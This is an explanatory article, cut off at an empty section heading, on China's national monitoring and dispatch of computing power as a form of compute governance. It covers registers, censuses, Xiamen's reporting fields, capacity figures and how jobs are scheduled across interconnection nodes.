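# National monitoring and dispatch of computing power as a form of compute governance

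## Computing power and why states try to manage it

Computing power, often shortened to compute, is the capacity of machines to carry out calculations. In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), the term mostly means the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Compute governance means using control over compute, or knowledge of it, to influence how people develop and use AI. Governments have so far done this mainly through export controls, subsidies and reporting rules.

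National monitoring and dispatch is a newer form of compute governance. In monitoring, a state body regularly collects data on where computing capacity is, what it consists of and how busy it is. In dispatch, a body sends jobs to machines it does not own, across many sites and owners. China has gone furthest with both. *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (China Daily, 2026) reported that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) announced coordinated nationwide monitoring of computing power in September 2026. Nationwide dispatch was still being built.

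### Chips, data centres and operations

An AI accelerator is a chip that does many simple multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of a neural network's computation. The most common kind, the graphics processing unit (GPU), began as hardware for drawing images. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the current era of AI to around 2010 to 2012, when researchers first trained neural networks on GPUs.

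AI developers need many accelerators, which are housed in data centres. These are industrial buildings that supply thousands of computers with electricity, cooling and network links. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon system with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Few AI developers own facilities like this. Most rent from a public cloud, a company that lets outside customers run jobs on its machines over the internet. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate this market. A chip's owner and its user are therefore often different parties, and a government that has a list of owners may know very little about the users.

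Developers use the chips for training and inference. Training creates a model by processing enormous quantities of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers, often on thousands of tightly linked chips. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a question. A single copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, but popular services run many copies for millions of people, so inference takes the larger share of computing power overall. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90% of its machine-learning workload. A training run can usually wait in a queue, but inference often has to happen immediately because someone is waiting at a keyboard or a surgeon is operating remotely.

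Engineers rate computers in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), where one operation is the addition or multiplication of two numbers with a fractional part. A PFLOPS is 10^15 operations per second and an EFLOPS is 10^18. An H100 chip runs at about one PFLOPS, so an EFLOPS is very roughly a thousand of these chips.

That rating depends on numerical precision, the number of binary digits (bits) the chip uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes calculations faster but less precise. The H100 reaches its one PFLOPS at 16 bits, about double that at 8 bits, and less than a tenth of it at the 64 bits that many scientific simulations need. A capacity figure is therefore almost meaningless unless it states the precision. Chinese official totals for "intelligent computing", the capacity built on AI accelerators, use 16 bits.

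FLOPS is a speed. The size of a training run is a total, the number of operations from start to finish:

total operations = operations per second × share of that speed actually achieved × seconds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set thresholds for both quantities. It required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and owners to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or 100 EFLOPS. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would take a million seconds, just under twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations, or about a month at 40% of full speed. A register of capacity records only speed, so calculating the total also requires a record of which job ran on which machines and for how long.

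### The case for governing AI through compute

The standard statement of the idea is a 2024 paper by Sastry and eighteen colleagues from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. They credit Tim Hwang with recognizing the importance of compute as early as 2018, but most later discussion starts from their framework.

They argue first that compute matters. The amount used for notable AI systems had doubled about every six months, growing some 350-million-fold in thirteen years, and using more of it had reliably produced more capable models. They also argue that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects, in which they identify four properties useful for governance.

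Large concentrations of chips are detectable because they fill buildings the size of several football fields and need permits and a great deal of electricity. Chips are also excludable, since whoever holds one can cut a user off, and two users cannot have the same capacity at the same moment. By contrast, the American government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are quantifiable because inspectors can count them and look up their specifications. Their supply chain is also concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and Nvidia held over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU designs.

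The authors derive three uses from these properties. Visibility means knowing who develops and deploys advanced AI. Their suggestions include compulsory reporting by cloud companies, an international register of chips, and methods of checking workloads without exposing a customer's data. Allocation means changing who gets capacity and for what, for example by subsidising university researchers. Enforcement means responding when somebody breaks a rule. The enforcement proposals are more speculative, such as physical limits on how many chips a user can link together, or a lock on risky training runs that opens only when several parties agree.

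Monitoring corresponds fairly closely to visibility, and dispatch to allocation. Enforcement has no such counterpart, although a body that routes jobs could in principle refuse some.

Detectability is probably the weakest of the four properties. Sastry and colleagues concede that finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it, and that most large data centres hold ordinary hardware. They also warn that compute governance could threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power, and they recommend excluding small-scale and non-AI computing from it. The Chinese schemes, however, also cover general-purpose computing.

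Some of these conditions have changed since 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The paper had noted that detection would get harder if developers could spread one training run over many sites. In October 2026 the Chinese network scientist Liu Yunjie cited tests in which training across sites 2,000 kilometres apart reached 98% of the efficiency of a single cluster, according to Ginger River's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*. The supply chain may also become less concentrated, since MIIT is steering the sector toward Chinese-made chips, according to City News Service's *China's Telecom Blueprint Pairs 6G Ambitions With AI Infrastructure Push*. This last change matters less for a state monitoring its own territory than for one trying to restrain a rival, because Beijing has legal authority over data centres in China regardless of who made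 their chips.

### Demand in the east, power in the west

China's project grew out of a more ordinary worry about waste. *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026) explains that most customers are in the eastern provinces, where new data centres are expensive, while the west has land and energy but few local users. A China Mobile manager quoted by Global Times put the price of electricity for computing centres at about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour in Inner Mongolia, against 0.76 to 0.80 yuan around Beijing and in the Yangtze River Delta. For a steady load of 25 megawatts, the size of the Amazon system above, the difference comes to roughly 100 million yuan a year.

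The second problem was that computing facilities had been built separately. *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026) describes numerous "computing silos" with scattered resources and incompatible standards. *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (周, 2026), a dispatch for the state news agency Xinhua, lists unclear resource counts and slow monitoring among the difficulties that the ministry's platform was meant to fix. Some capacity also stood idle. In 2023 MIIT and its partner agencies already wanted a stronger case for new projects where less than half of existing data-centre space was in use.

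Meanwhile, demand grew so fast that by March 2026 Chinese AI services were processing more than 140 trillion tokens a day (a token is a fragment of text that a model reads or writes), over a thousand times the volume two years before. American export controls made the best chips hard to buy, which gave planners another reason to get more out of the chips they had. Liu makes this argument explicitly and calls computing power a matter of national security.

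The main response was "East Data, West Computing", a programme launched in 2022 to place data centres in western regions with cheap renewable energy and connect them to eastern users. It has eight national hubs. Four serve the main centres of demand: Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei; the Yangtze delta around Shanghai; the Greater Bay Area of Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macao; and Chengdu and Chongqing, which planners group with the coast although they are far inland. The other four are Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia. The hubs contain ten designated clusters of data centres.

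Wang and Wu report that by the end of March 2026 the hubs held more than 80% of the country's intelligent computing capacity. Half of the hubs are the demand regions, so this figure is evidence that capacity is concentrated, but only weak evidence that it has moved west. Inner Mongolia's share, about one-seventh of the national total in May, is better evidence of a westward shift. Growth there has been fast enough to cause concern. When Xi Jinping visited the Ulanqab hub in October 2026, he praised the industry and also warned against disorderly expansion.

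Chinese officials most often cite efficiency as the reason for linking computing resources. In MIIT's *提升我国公共算力使用效率和服务水平* (2025), the ministry's communications bureau said it aimed to make computing as convenient to use as water or electricity. Oversight receives less emphasis. Sputnik's *中国算力平台* (2026) lists support for industry regulation among the benefits of the monitoring data, alongside policymaking and innovation. This refers to regulating the computing industry, which is quite different from Sastry and colleagues' concern with dangerous models.

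### Four systems with similar names

Several Chinese bodies set to work on these problems in parallel, and their platforms are easy to confuse.

The China Computing Power Platform is behind the September 2026 announcement. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, has been building it with industry partners since 2017, according to Sputnik. Its Shanxi province section began trial operation in December 2024, according to China Daily's *China Computing Power Platform goes online in Shanxi* (2024).

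The monitoring and dispatch platform is a separate system, with a test installation at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. Its figures come from the National Data Administration (NDA), the agency in charge of data policy. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* summarises the NDA's review of 2025, in which the agency reported that a national trial platform was running and could schedule a small part of the country's capacity.

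The computing interconnection nodes are a network of exchanges consisting of one national node and additional regional and industry nodes. They issue standard codes to computing resources so that other platforms can find, describe and call them. Under the official construction plan, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, companies build the marketplace and the provincial communications administrations build the parts that assign codes and monitor operations.

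The science ministry started the National Supercomputing Internet, which began with supercomputing centres. JW Insights reported in 2023 that a consortium funds and operates it. At launch, it carried more than 3,200 products from over 200 providers, according to China Daily's *Supercomputing network to boost digital economy*.

| System | Sponsor | Purpose | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Computing Power Platform | MIIT, through CAICT | Monitor capacity through provincial platforms; list computing services for sale | Work began in 2017; first ten provincial links in August 2025 |
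| Monitoring and dispatch platform | NDA; test system at Pengcheng Laboratory | Track capacity in real time and try out dispatch | In operation by the NDA's review of 2025 |
| Computing interconnection nodes | MIIT and provincial authorities, with companies as builders | Give resources common codes and interfaces | Action plan in May 2025; call for nodes in February 2026 |
| National Supercomputing Internet | Ministry of Science and Technology, with a consortium as operator | Share supercomputing resources and sell computing and software | Construction began in April 2023; launch in April 2024 |

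A fifth name, the "National Integrated Computing Power and Network Scheduling Platform", appears in older news stories. CAICT and the operator China Telecom presented the platform under that name in June 2023, and *CAICT, China Telecom Unveil Country's First National Computing Power Scheduling Platform* (Liao, 2023) described it as the first of its kind.

### Policy steps from 2021 to November 2026

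CAICT's chief engineer, He Baohong, told the September 2026 conference that policy attention had moved from building facilities to whether anyone can see, schedule and use them. The sequence of documents supports his claim.

- May 2021: The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, and three other bodies published the plan for national computing hubs.
- February 2022: The government launched "East Data, West Computing".
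- October 2023: Six bodies issued MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), with early provisions for network monitoring and for scheduling platforms at several levels.
- December 2023: The NDRC and other departments issued opinions on deepening the programme and building a national integrated computing network.
- May 2025: MIIT published its interconnection plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, with the goal of basically connecting public computing power (capacity offered to outside users) nationwide by 2028.
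- January 2026: MIIT set the end of the year as the target for automated monitoring of all 31 provincial-level regions and of key computing companies, according to 李 in the newspaper Securities Daily.
- 6 February 2026: MIIT called for the construction of regional and industry interconnection nodes.
- June 2026: MIIT issued guidelines on AI and communications, including a 2028 target for fast city-level access to computing, as reported in Global Times' *China’s top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure*.
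- 7 September 2026: MIIT released its 2026–30 plan for the communications sector, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), which includes further work on automated monitoring and on matching supply with demand.
- 12 September 2026: The China Computing Power Platform's operators announced links to all 31 regions, up from ten in August 2025, as reported by 卢 (2026), in *全国算力“一张网、一盘棋、一体化”发展格局基本形成*.
- 9 October 2026: The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, endorsed the integrated network in opinions that National Law Review's *China Issues Opinion on Developing New Quality Productive Forces* translates.
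- October 2026: The Party's cyberspace commission included faster construction of the network in its informatisation plan for 2026–30, according to Yesky's *《国家信息化“十五五”规划》印发，部署 6G 商用与全国一体化算力网*.
- 26 November 2026: MIIT, the NDRC and the Cyberspace Administration of China published a roadmap to 2030 that includes a unified national platform to monitor and schedule computing, as reported in Global Times' *China Unveils 2030 Roadmap for Next-generation Networks* (2026). Its inclusion suggests that the three agencies do not yet regard any of the existing systems as that platform.

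## Monitoring: what the state counts and how good the count is

Between 2024 and January 2026, Chinese ministries ordered three schemes to monitor computing power. The schemes differ considerably in which machines they cover, how much detail they collect and how often they collect it, but all three get most of their information from the companies that run the machines.

### A register, a census and automatic reports

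The register was the simplest monitoring method. MIIT ordered a survey of computing resources for 2024, and the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于开展 2024 年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025) passed the order on to local companies on 6 January 2025. The companies had a week to enter every centre larger than 100 standard racks in the China Computing Power Platform's registration system.

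A standard rack here means 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold is 250 kilowatts. That would run about 200 H100 chips at the power draw of the Amazon system described earlier. Such a site would need roughly sixteen years at full speed to perform 10^26 operations. The register therefore misses small local sites, but none that could train a leading model on its own.

The census came three months later. The NDRC, MIIT and the NDA ordered it jointly, with midnight at the end of 31 March 2025 as the reference time. Shanghai's instructions, *关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025), went to telecom operators, data-centre companies and cloud companies. They covered general-purpose and intelligent computing, including sites under construction or planned. Companies had to report the number of chips, the share made in China, investment, computing capacity, the number of racks, the share of rack space filled, the share of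 green electricity and the designed power usage effectiveness (total electricity use divided by the part that reaches the computers).

Planners could use the added chip questions to see how far each site depended on foreign suppliers, which a list of buildings and racks would not show. But the census was soon out of date. A year after the census date, the official national total was two and a half times as large.

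In January 2026 MIIT turned to automatic reporting. According to China Central Television's *工业和信息化部:全面开展算力态势感知自动化监测工作* (2026), regions and "key computing companies" were to join through the China Computing Power Platform, in two batches, by the end of the year. The ministry also ordered a mechanism for verifying data quality and expected regions and companies to use the results when deciding what to build.

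A draft technical standard from a trade association in Guangxi, *算力监控平台建设技术规范* (2026), shows what automatic reporting could involve. It cites the ministry's order and describes how data would pass from the data centre to a local platform and then to a higher-level one. Software would read processor use and GPU load at least once a minute, and less important indicators every five minutes. It would also collect the type, priority and duration of each task and the length of the queue. For machines that belong to someone else, the draft gives preference to non-intrusive methods, such as standard software interfaces or analysis of network traffic. For a platform's own machines, it allows monitoring software on the servers.

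This is a non-binding discussion draft from April 2026. It is also rough. The English title on its cover is "Clinical Auxiliary Examination Management Specifications", presumably left over from a medical template. The draft is better evidence of what engineers think automatic monitoring should collect than of what the national platform receives.

| Method | Machines | Facts | Frequency | Who reports |
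|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register, 2024 | Centres above 100 standard racks | Site details and indicators | Annual survey | Companies, online |
| Census, 31 March 2025 | Existing, unfinished and planned sites | Capacity, chip numbers, domestic share, investment, energy | Once | Companies, on stamped paper and a USB stick |
| Automated monitoring, from January 2026 | All 31 regions and key companies | Data on computing resources | Automatic | Companies' systems, through regional platforms or directly |

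Automation makes reports more frequent and removes typing errors. It also makes casual exaggeration harder, because someone would have to falsify a stream of readings rather than one number on a form. But the company running a data centre still decides which servers to connect and how to describe them.

### What a provider in Xiamen sends each day

The city of Xiamen issued a list of data fields for its own dispatch platform in November 2025, two months before the ministry's order. *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025) is a manual for programmers who connect a computing centre to the city's system, so it specifies the exact content of each message. The national platform may collect more or fewer fields.

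| Subject | Fields in the daily report |
|---|---|
| Building | A name and an identification number for each pool of machines |
| Chips and servers | For each AI card: number, brand, model, rated speed and host server. For each GPU server: name, number, pool, processors, cores and memory. For each storage server: name, number, pool and capacity |
| Load | Share of GPUs, processors, memory and storage allocated to customers; capacity sold and unsold; for each customer, 24 hourly readings of GPU, processor, memory, storage, GPU-memory and network use |
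| Customer | Name, organisation code and industry; capacity rented that day, split into Chinese and Nvidia chips; total customers and new customers that month |

Providers report contracts through a second interface. For each contract, they enter the contract number, customer, price, dates, field of application and a description, and upload the accompanying files.

City officials can see which company rents how much computing power, from whom, at what price, on whose chips, and how busy those chips were at a given hour. The fields don't include the building's address, electricity use, cooling or racks, although a city presumably has other records of these.

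The technical gaps matter more. Providers do not report how the chips are connected, which largely determines whether a group of them can train a large model. Nor do they report individual jobs. There is no field for which model a customer is running, whether the work is training or inference, or how many chips a job occupies. The contract form has thirteen codes for fields of application, from smart transport to smart industrial parks, but none for developing a general-purpose model. A provider could mention such a model in the free-text description, but the entries for a new language model and a busy customer-service chatbot could easily be similar.

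Every message also carries a label for the type of pool, and the only permitted value is "public". This suggests that the system covers capacity offered to outside customers and excludes companies' private clusters. MIIT's interconnection nodes are similarly limited, since the ministry's 2025 action plan covers only public computing power. These platforms may therefore hold less information about the largest AI developers than about the small firms that rent from a municipal computing centre.

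### What the ministry announced in September 2026

The announcement came at the China Computing Power Conference, held in Langfang from 11 to 13 September. 周 quotes CAICT's He Baohong, who said that with all 31 regional platforms connected it was possible to find out how much computing power the country had, see its condition and monitor its operation.

The link-up was early. When the first ten regions joined in August 2025, the operators expected to connect all 31 by 2028, according to *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025). The ministry's January target covered both the regions and the key computing companies, but reports of the announcement mention only the regions. They also omit the share of national capacity, the number of sites and the reporting interval.

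Dispatch was the next step. A longer account by 林 in the newspaper 人民邮电报 lists the platform's coming tasks as a better mechanism for nationwide coordinated dispatch, more sharing between regions, and faster rollout of integrated dispatch. The article also says that China has entered a new stage of "full-chain dispatch". The list of tasks is the better guide, since dispatch would not need a faster rollout if it were already working nationwide.

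林 also reports that the platform had accumulated billions of monitoring records. Reading one indicator once a minute on one machine produces about 526,000 records a year, so five billion records would cover fewer than 10,000 machines for a year. China's intelligent computing capacity in June 2026 was equivalent to more than two million H100 chips. The platform therefore probably holds summaries for whole sites, or readings at longer intervals, rather than a minute-by-minute record of every chip.

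### All 31 regions, but 59% of capacity

The NDA's monitoring and dispatch platform has a more informative measure of coverage. At the end of March 2026, it covered 1.37 million of the country's 1.88 million PFLOPS of intelligent computing, or about 72%, according to CGTN (2026). This is consistent with the claim about 31 regions because the two platforms count different things.

MIIT's operators count connected regions, while the NDA counts capacity. A province qualifies as connected once its platform exchanges data with the national one, even if only a few of the province's data centres report to it. The NDA's platform also started from different areas. Wang and Wu explain that it covers the ten data-centre clusters in the eight national hubs, plus some areas outside the hubs. At the end of 2025 it covered 1,129 computing facilities, according to Global Times.

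The NDA's coverage is incomplete even inside the hubs. The hubs' share in March was more than 80%, or over 1.5 million PFLOPS, but the platform monitored only 1.37 million in the whole country, so at least 130,000 PFLOPS in the hubs went unmonitored. A likely reason is that a new data centre can easily be in a hub but outside its designated clusters.

Coverage then fell to 59%. At the end of July the platform monitored 1.45 million of 2.45 million PFLOPS, according to *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (高 and 向, 2026). In four months the total had grown by 570,000 PFLOPS, but monitored capacity had grown by only 80,000. Using MIIT's total instead makes little difference, since its figures for June and September imply about 2.32 million PFLOPS at the end of July, which would put coverage at 62%.

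A third national system, the national computing internet service platform, covers less computing power. It is part of the interconnection project. According to the news site udn, MIIT's Han Xia told a conference in Wuhan that the platform had gathered 362 EFLOPS and issued 11.98 million computing identifiers by the end of September. The 362 EFLOPS is 14% of the national total. The low share is less surprising in this case because the project is only for public computing power.

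All of these are measures of what a platform can see. The share to which it can send jobs is much smaller.

### How much capacity China has

The latest national total is 2,592 EFLOPS of intelligent computing at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year. This is equivalent to about 2.6 million H100 chips. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026) reported the total from the World Computing Conference in Hunan, along with a count of 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each. The ministry's own data release of 24 November, summarised in IThome's *我国前三季度数字产业收入 32.41 万亿元*, gives the same total.

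Earlier totals come from two groups of official sources, which sometimes differ. For March 2026, the MIIT figure in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) matches the NDA's. For June, Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives MIIT's total, but the director of the National Institute of Data Development put it at 2.4 million PFLOPS (2,400 EFLOPS), according to Internet Info Agency (2026). The gap of 215 EFLOPS is nearly 10% of MIIT's total, or roughly 215,000 H100s.

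| End of | MIIT, EFLOPS | NDA and National Institute of Data Development, EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 90 | – |
| March 2025 | 748 | – |
| June 2025 | 788 | – |
| December 2025 | – | 1,590 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1,880 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2,400 |
| July 2026 | – | 2,450 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | – |

The first two rows are much stranger. Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) gives MIIT's figures for the end of 2024 as 90 EFLOPS of intelligent computing out of 280 in total. Digital China Summit (2025) gives the ministry's figure for three months later as 748 EFLOPS of intelligent computing, or 35% of the total. If both are right, intelligent computing grew eightfold in three months, and all other computing grew from 190 EFLOPS to nearly 1,400.

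No country installs computers that fast, so the ministry most likely changed how it measures computing power, perhaps by rating the same chips at a lower numerical precision. A growth curve drawn through the end of 2024 will mostly reflect this change.

Since then the ministry's figures have been consistent. The 177% annual growth that China Daily gives for June 2026 matches the totals of 788 and 2,185. But the total for all kinds of computing has moved oddly again. The head of the NDA put it above 3.1 million PFLOPS (3,100 EFLOPS) in November 2026, according to Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году*. Subtracting intelligent computing leaves about 510 EFLOPS for everything else, down from nearly 1,400 in early 2025. China has surely not scrapped most of its ordinary servers, so the two totals must use different definitions.

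The market research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur estimated 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* (2026). Their growth rate implies about 1,370 EFLOPS for 2025, some 14% below the NDA's figure. The official total had already passed their 2026 estimate by September. These outside estimates are reasonable support for the order of magnitude of the official figures, but weaker support for the growth rate. Inspur also has a commercial interest in high estimates because it sells servers.

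### What a total hides

**Precision.** China measures each type of computing at a different numerical precision. Shenzhen Municipal Government's *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划（2024-2025）* sets targets for general-purpose computing at 32 bits, intelligent computing at 16 and supercomputing at 64. The sum of the three has no clear physical meaning. The 16-bit totals for intelligent computing are usable on their own, but Xiamen's form has a field for each card's speed and none for the precision. Its worked example lists two different Huawei cards at 280 trillion operations per second each, and an official reading it could not tell whether the two numbers are comparable.

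Confusion over precision has already produced one sensational comparison. In April 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that China's 1,882 EFLOPS was more than 6,000 times the Chinese capacity on the TOP500 list of supercomputers, and some experts suspected a hidden pool of machines. According to 陳's summary in *南華早報：中國工信部公布最新智能算力數字驚人！高出預估6000多倍*, the computer scientist Jack Dongarra explained the gap by saying that China had stopped submitting details of its most advanced machines and that ratings for AI computing usually run higher than those for general-purpose computing. Two months later, a single new Chinese entry on the list cut the ratio to below 1,000.

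**Peak and delivered performance.** That new entry, a machine called LingKun in Shenzhen, also shows how far a computer's rated speed can exceed its speed on useful work. TOP500 (2026) lists its theoretical peak as 2,736 PFLOPS. It reached 2,198 PFLOPS, or 80% of the peak, on Linpack, a test that solves a large, dense system of equations and suits the hardware well. On HPCG, where processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, it reached 22 PFLOPS, less than 1% of the peak.

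LingKun is a scientific supercomputer, so these percentages do not carry over to AI training, whose arithmetic is closer to Linpack's. But capacity registers list peak speeds. In Xiamen, a provider whose chip has a range of rated speeds must enter the highest. The hourly readings do not correct for this, because GPU utilisation normally means the share of time a chip is doing anything at all, however slowly.

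**Unused chips.** A chip counts towards capacity once a company has installed it, whether or not anyone uses it. Chinese sources measure use in at least three ways. The census recorded how much rack space held equipment. Xiamen's "usage rate" is the share of capacity that customers have rented, so a pool that is half rented has a rate of 50% even if the customers never log in. The hourly readings come closest to measuring actual work. Xinhua reported MIIT's national utilisation rate, 71.4% in June 2026, without defining it, so it could in principle be any of these.

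**Double counting.** One cluster may belong to a company that reports directly to MIIT, be in a province that reports through its own platform, and also appear on the NDA's platform and the interconnection platform. Adding the platforms' figures together could therefore count it more than once. Double counting is a less obvious risk within MIIT's own system, where the January order requires data from both regions and companies, and someone has to match the two. Xiamen gives every card an identification number, which would help if other platforms used the same numbers. National computing identifiers could eventually make this matching possible across platforms.

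Conversely, better counting can look like growth. MIIT's total rose by 5% in the second quarter of 2025 and then by about a third in the third quarter, judging by the annual growth rate reported in 2026. New clusters may account for all of that increase, but the census had just finished, and the official totals do not separate new chips from newly counted ones.

**Incentives.** Officials and companies have reasons to overstate computing capacity. The ministry's plan sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS for 2030, so others will judge the ministry by the figure it collects. Provinces compete to be computing centres, and providers looking for customers have no reason to understate their capacity.

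Companies also have reasons to underreport. A firm that obtained Nvidia chips in breach of American export controls is unlikely to want to list them by model in a government database. Others may want to hide their capacity from competitors or stay below the size at which energy rules apply. I expect exaggeration to be more common among public computing centres and concealment to be more common among private AI companies, but this is a guess based on their incentives.

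### Checks on the data

The census relied mainly on holding companies responsible for the accuracy of their data. Shanghai's instructions gave each company primary responsibility for its answers, which it could not normally change after submission. The city promised to trace bad data and hold companies to account. It also banned anyone involved from leaking or selling the data, which protects quality as much as privacy, because companies answer more frankly when they trust the recipient. But companies had only five days between the notice and the deadline, which is little time for a careful inventory of chips, racks and investment.

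Automated systems add technical checks. Providers in Xiamen encrypt and sign every message, so the city can be fairly sure that it came from the right company and wasn't altered on the way. These checks don't show whether the numbers in the message are true. The Guangxi draft would go further by having software look for missing, abnormal and duplicate values. It would also require data collection to be 98% accurate, but it doesn't specify an independent measurement for checking that accuracy.

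The Xiamen fields allow some cross-checks. The speeds of all the cards should add up to the capacity sold plus the capacity unsold. The amounts rented by individual customers should add up to the capacity sold, and each customer should have a contract. A provider who invented a thousand chips could list them as permanently unsold, but would then have to explain why so much of its capacity never sells. Inventing customers would be riskier, because each one needs a real organisation code. Hidden chips are harder to catch this way, because a provider can leave out both the chips and the customer renting them.

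For those, somebody has to inspect the building or its electricity meter. Shanghai already does something similar for energy conservation. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展 2025 年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2025) announced written and on-site energy inspections that included data centres above 800 standard racks, or two megawatts. The inspectors check energy use and do not count chips. Still, if an operator reports 10 EFLOPS from chips no more efficient than the H100, the site should draw at least 12 megawatts before cooling. If a site draws that much and its operator reports almost no computing power, the operator should have to explain the discrepancy. The same commission runs the energy inspections and the computing surveys, so it could compare their records without new powers.

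## Scheduling: how a job is matched to machines elsewhere

A monitoring platform can show that a data centre in Inner Mongolia has 400 idle chips. Running a customer's job on them requires scheduling, which means assigning the job to particular machines at a particular time. Dispatch is scheduling across many sites and owners.

### One job from request to bill

Suppose an animation studio in Beijing wants to render part of a film overnight, turning digital models of its scenes into finished frames. The job suits distant machines because each frame can go to a different chip and the studio doesn't need the frames until morning.

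The best-documented way to match a job to machines elsewhere is through MIIT's interconnection nodes. The ministry's chief engineer, Zhong Zhihong, said 17 regional nodes had been approved, according to China Central Television. Under the official construction plan, each regional node has six core systems.

| System | Function |
|---|---|
| Service centre | Registers providers, takes users' requests and handles trading |
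| Identifier management | Issues a code for each computing resource and looks codes up |
| Resource aggregation | Connects to providers' systems and exchanges resource data with the national node |
| Selection | Searches a database of computing and network details and recommends options |
| Operational monitoring | Collects information while services are running |
| Security | Scans for vulnerabilities, assesses risks and protects the node's data and network |

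Industry nodes, which serve a single sector, have no identifier-management or monitoring system of their own and connect to a regional node.

The studio first has to describe its job in a form that software can process. CAICT proposes a format in *算力互联网体系架构研究报告* (2026), its study of how to link computing resources. A configuration file lists the job's owner, location, processors, chip type and scheduling preferences. The file accompanies the program code and its software dependencies, and each job has a unique task ID. In its file, the studio might request 400 GPUs for eight hours, a finish by 8 a.m. and the lowest price.

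The request goes to the service centre, which searches the aggregation and selection systems for suitable machines and network routes. The plan calls this step "interconnection scheduling", although it describes only a search. Separate "resale and scheduling" companies distribute jobs and make sure they run. These can be cloud companies, telecom operators or the node's own operator, and they must register with the node to qualify.

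Somebody then has to authorise the use of the machines, and in practice most of this happens long before the studio submits its job. In *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026), Shanghai invited suppliers to apply as partners and add capacity to its dispatch platforms. They had to promise to connect, report the type and scale of their resources and provide a stable service, normally for at least a year. Dispatch is therefore governed by contract, and the terms determine whether an owner can refuse a particular job.

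Next, the studio sends its scene files over the public internet or a dedicated line. The transfer can take long enough to rule out a distant site. The data centre's software then picks 400 chips, starts the job and reports its progress.

The usual unit for metering is the card-hour, meaning one accelerator card for one hour. The studio would use 3,200. The amount of computation in a card-hour depends on the card, so a low price per card-hour may just reflect a slow card. An H100 at full speed performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour, while the Huawei cards in Xiamen's worked example would perform about 1.0 × 10^18.

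Some providers avoid this problem by charging for results. In *智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）* (2026), CAICT describes AI services that charge by the token and rendering services that sell "computing beans" and deduct some for each finished job. The studio then doesn't need to know which chips did the work, and dispatch is easier because the provider can move the job to another site without renegotiating the price. The interconnection platforms can also settle payments between user, broker and data centre.

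### Codes for machines, records of jobs

The search works only if providers describe their machines in the same way, which computing identifiers are meant to ensure. All nodes obtain these identifiers through the national node, according to Shanghai's notice on industry nodes.

CAICT compares the identifier to a web address. The identifier describes a resource's owner, location, size and type of service. It can refer to a city, an availability zone (one or more data centres), a server or a single chip. Users don't normally type identifiers themselves. The platform translates a request such as "400 GPUs near Beijing" into the codes of matching resources and returns a list.

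Some information about computing resources hardly changes, such as the chip model, while some changes by the minute, such as how many chips are free. *分布式算力感知与调度技术白皮书* (2025), a white paper from the infrastructure company China Tower and two research institutions, proposes a three-part code that covers both. The first part gives location, type and supplier. The second describes the network and chips. The third holds measurements and the time the system took them, because an hour-old reading of free capacity may be useless.

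In December 2025 the national platform had 1.02 million identifiers, covering 117 EFLOPS from 136 providers. CAICT counts more than 7,000 computing providers in China, so about 2% had joined. By the following September the platform had issued nearly twelve times as many identifiers, but its capacity had only tripled. An identifier can stand for a whole pool or a single chip, so the number of identifiers is a poor measure of progress.

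The operational monitoring system collects data from the computing resources, the platforms, the scheduling between them and the applications. It does this through gateways, the software at the entrance to a provider's system that translates and routes requests. The node then reports to the national node. The plan specifies real-time collection but not the individual data fields.

Those fields matter for compute governance because a record with a task ID, a chip model and a number of card-hours would give an upper limit on the computation that went into one model. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the revoked American order, would take about 28 million card-hours on H100s at full speed. CAICT reports that the test networks of China's three big telecom operators had supplied just over 16 million card-hours in total by January 2026. Even if every card had been an H100, that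 total would not have been enough for one such run.

### Catalogues, brokers and central schedulers

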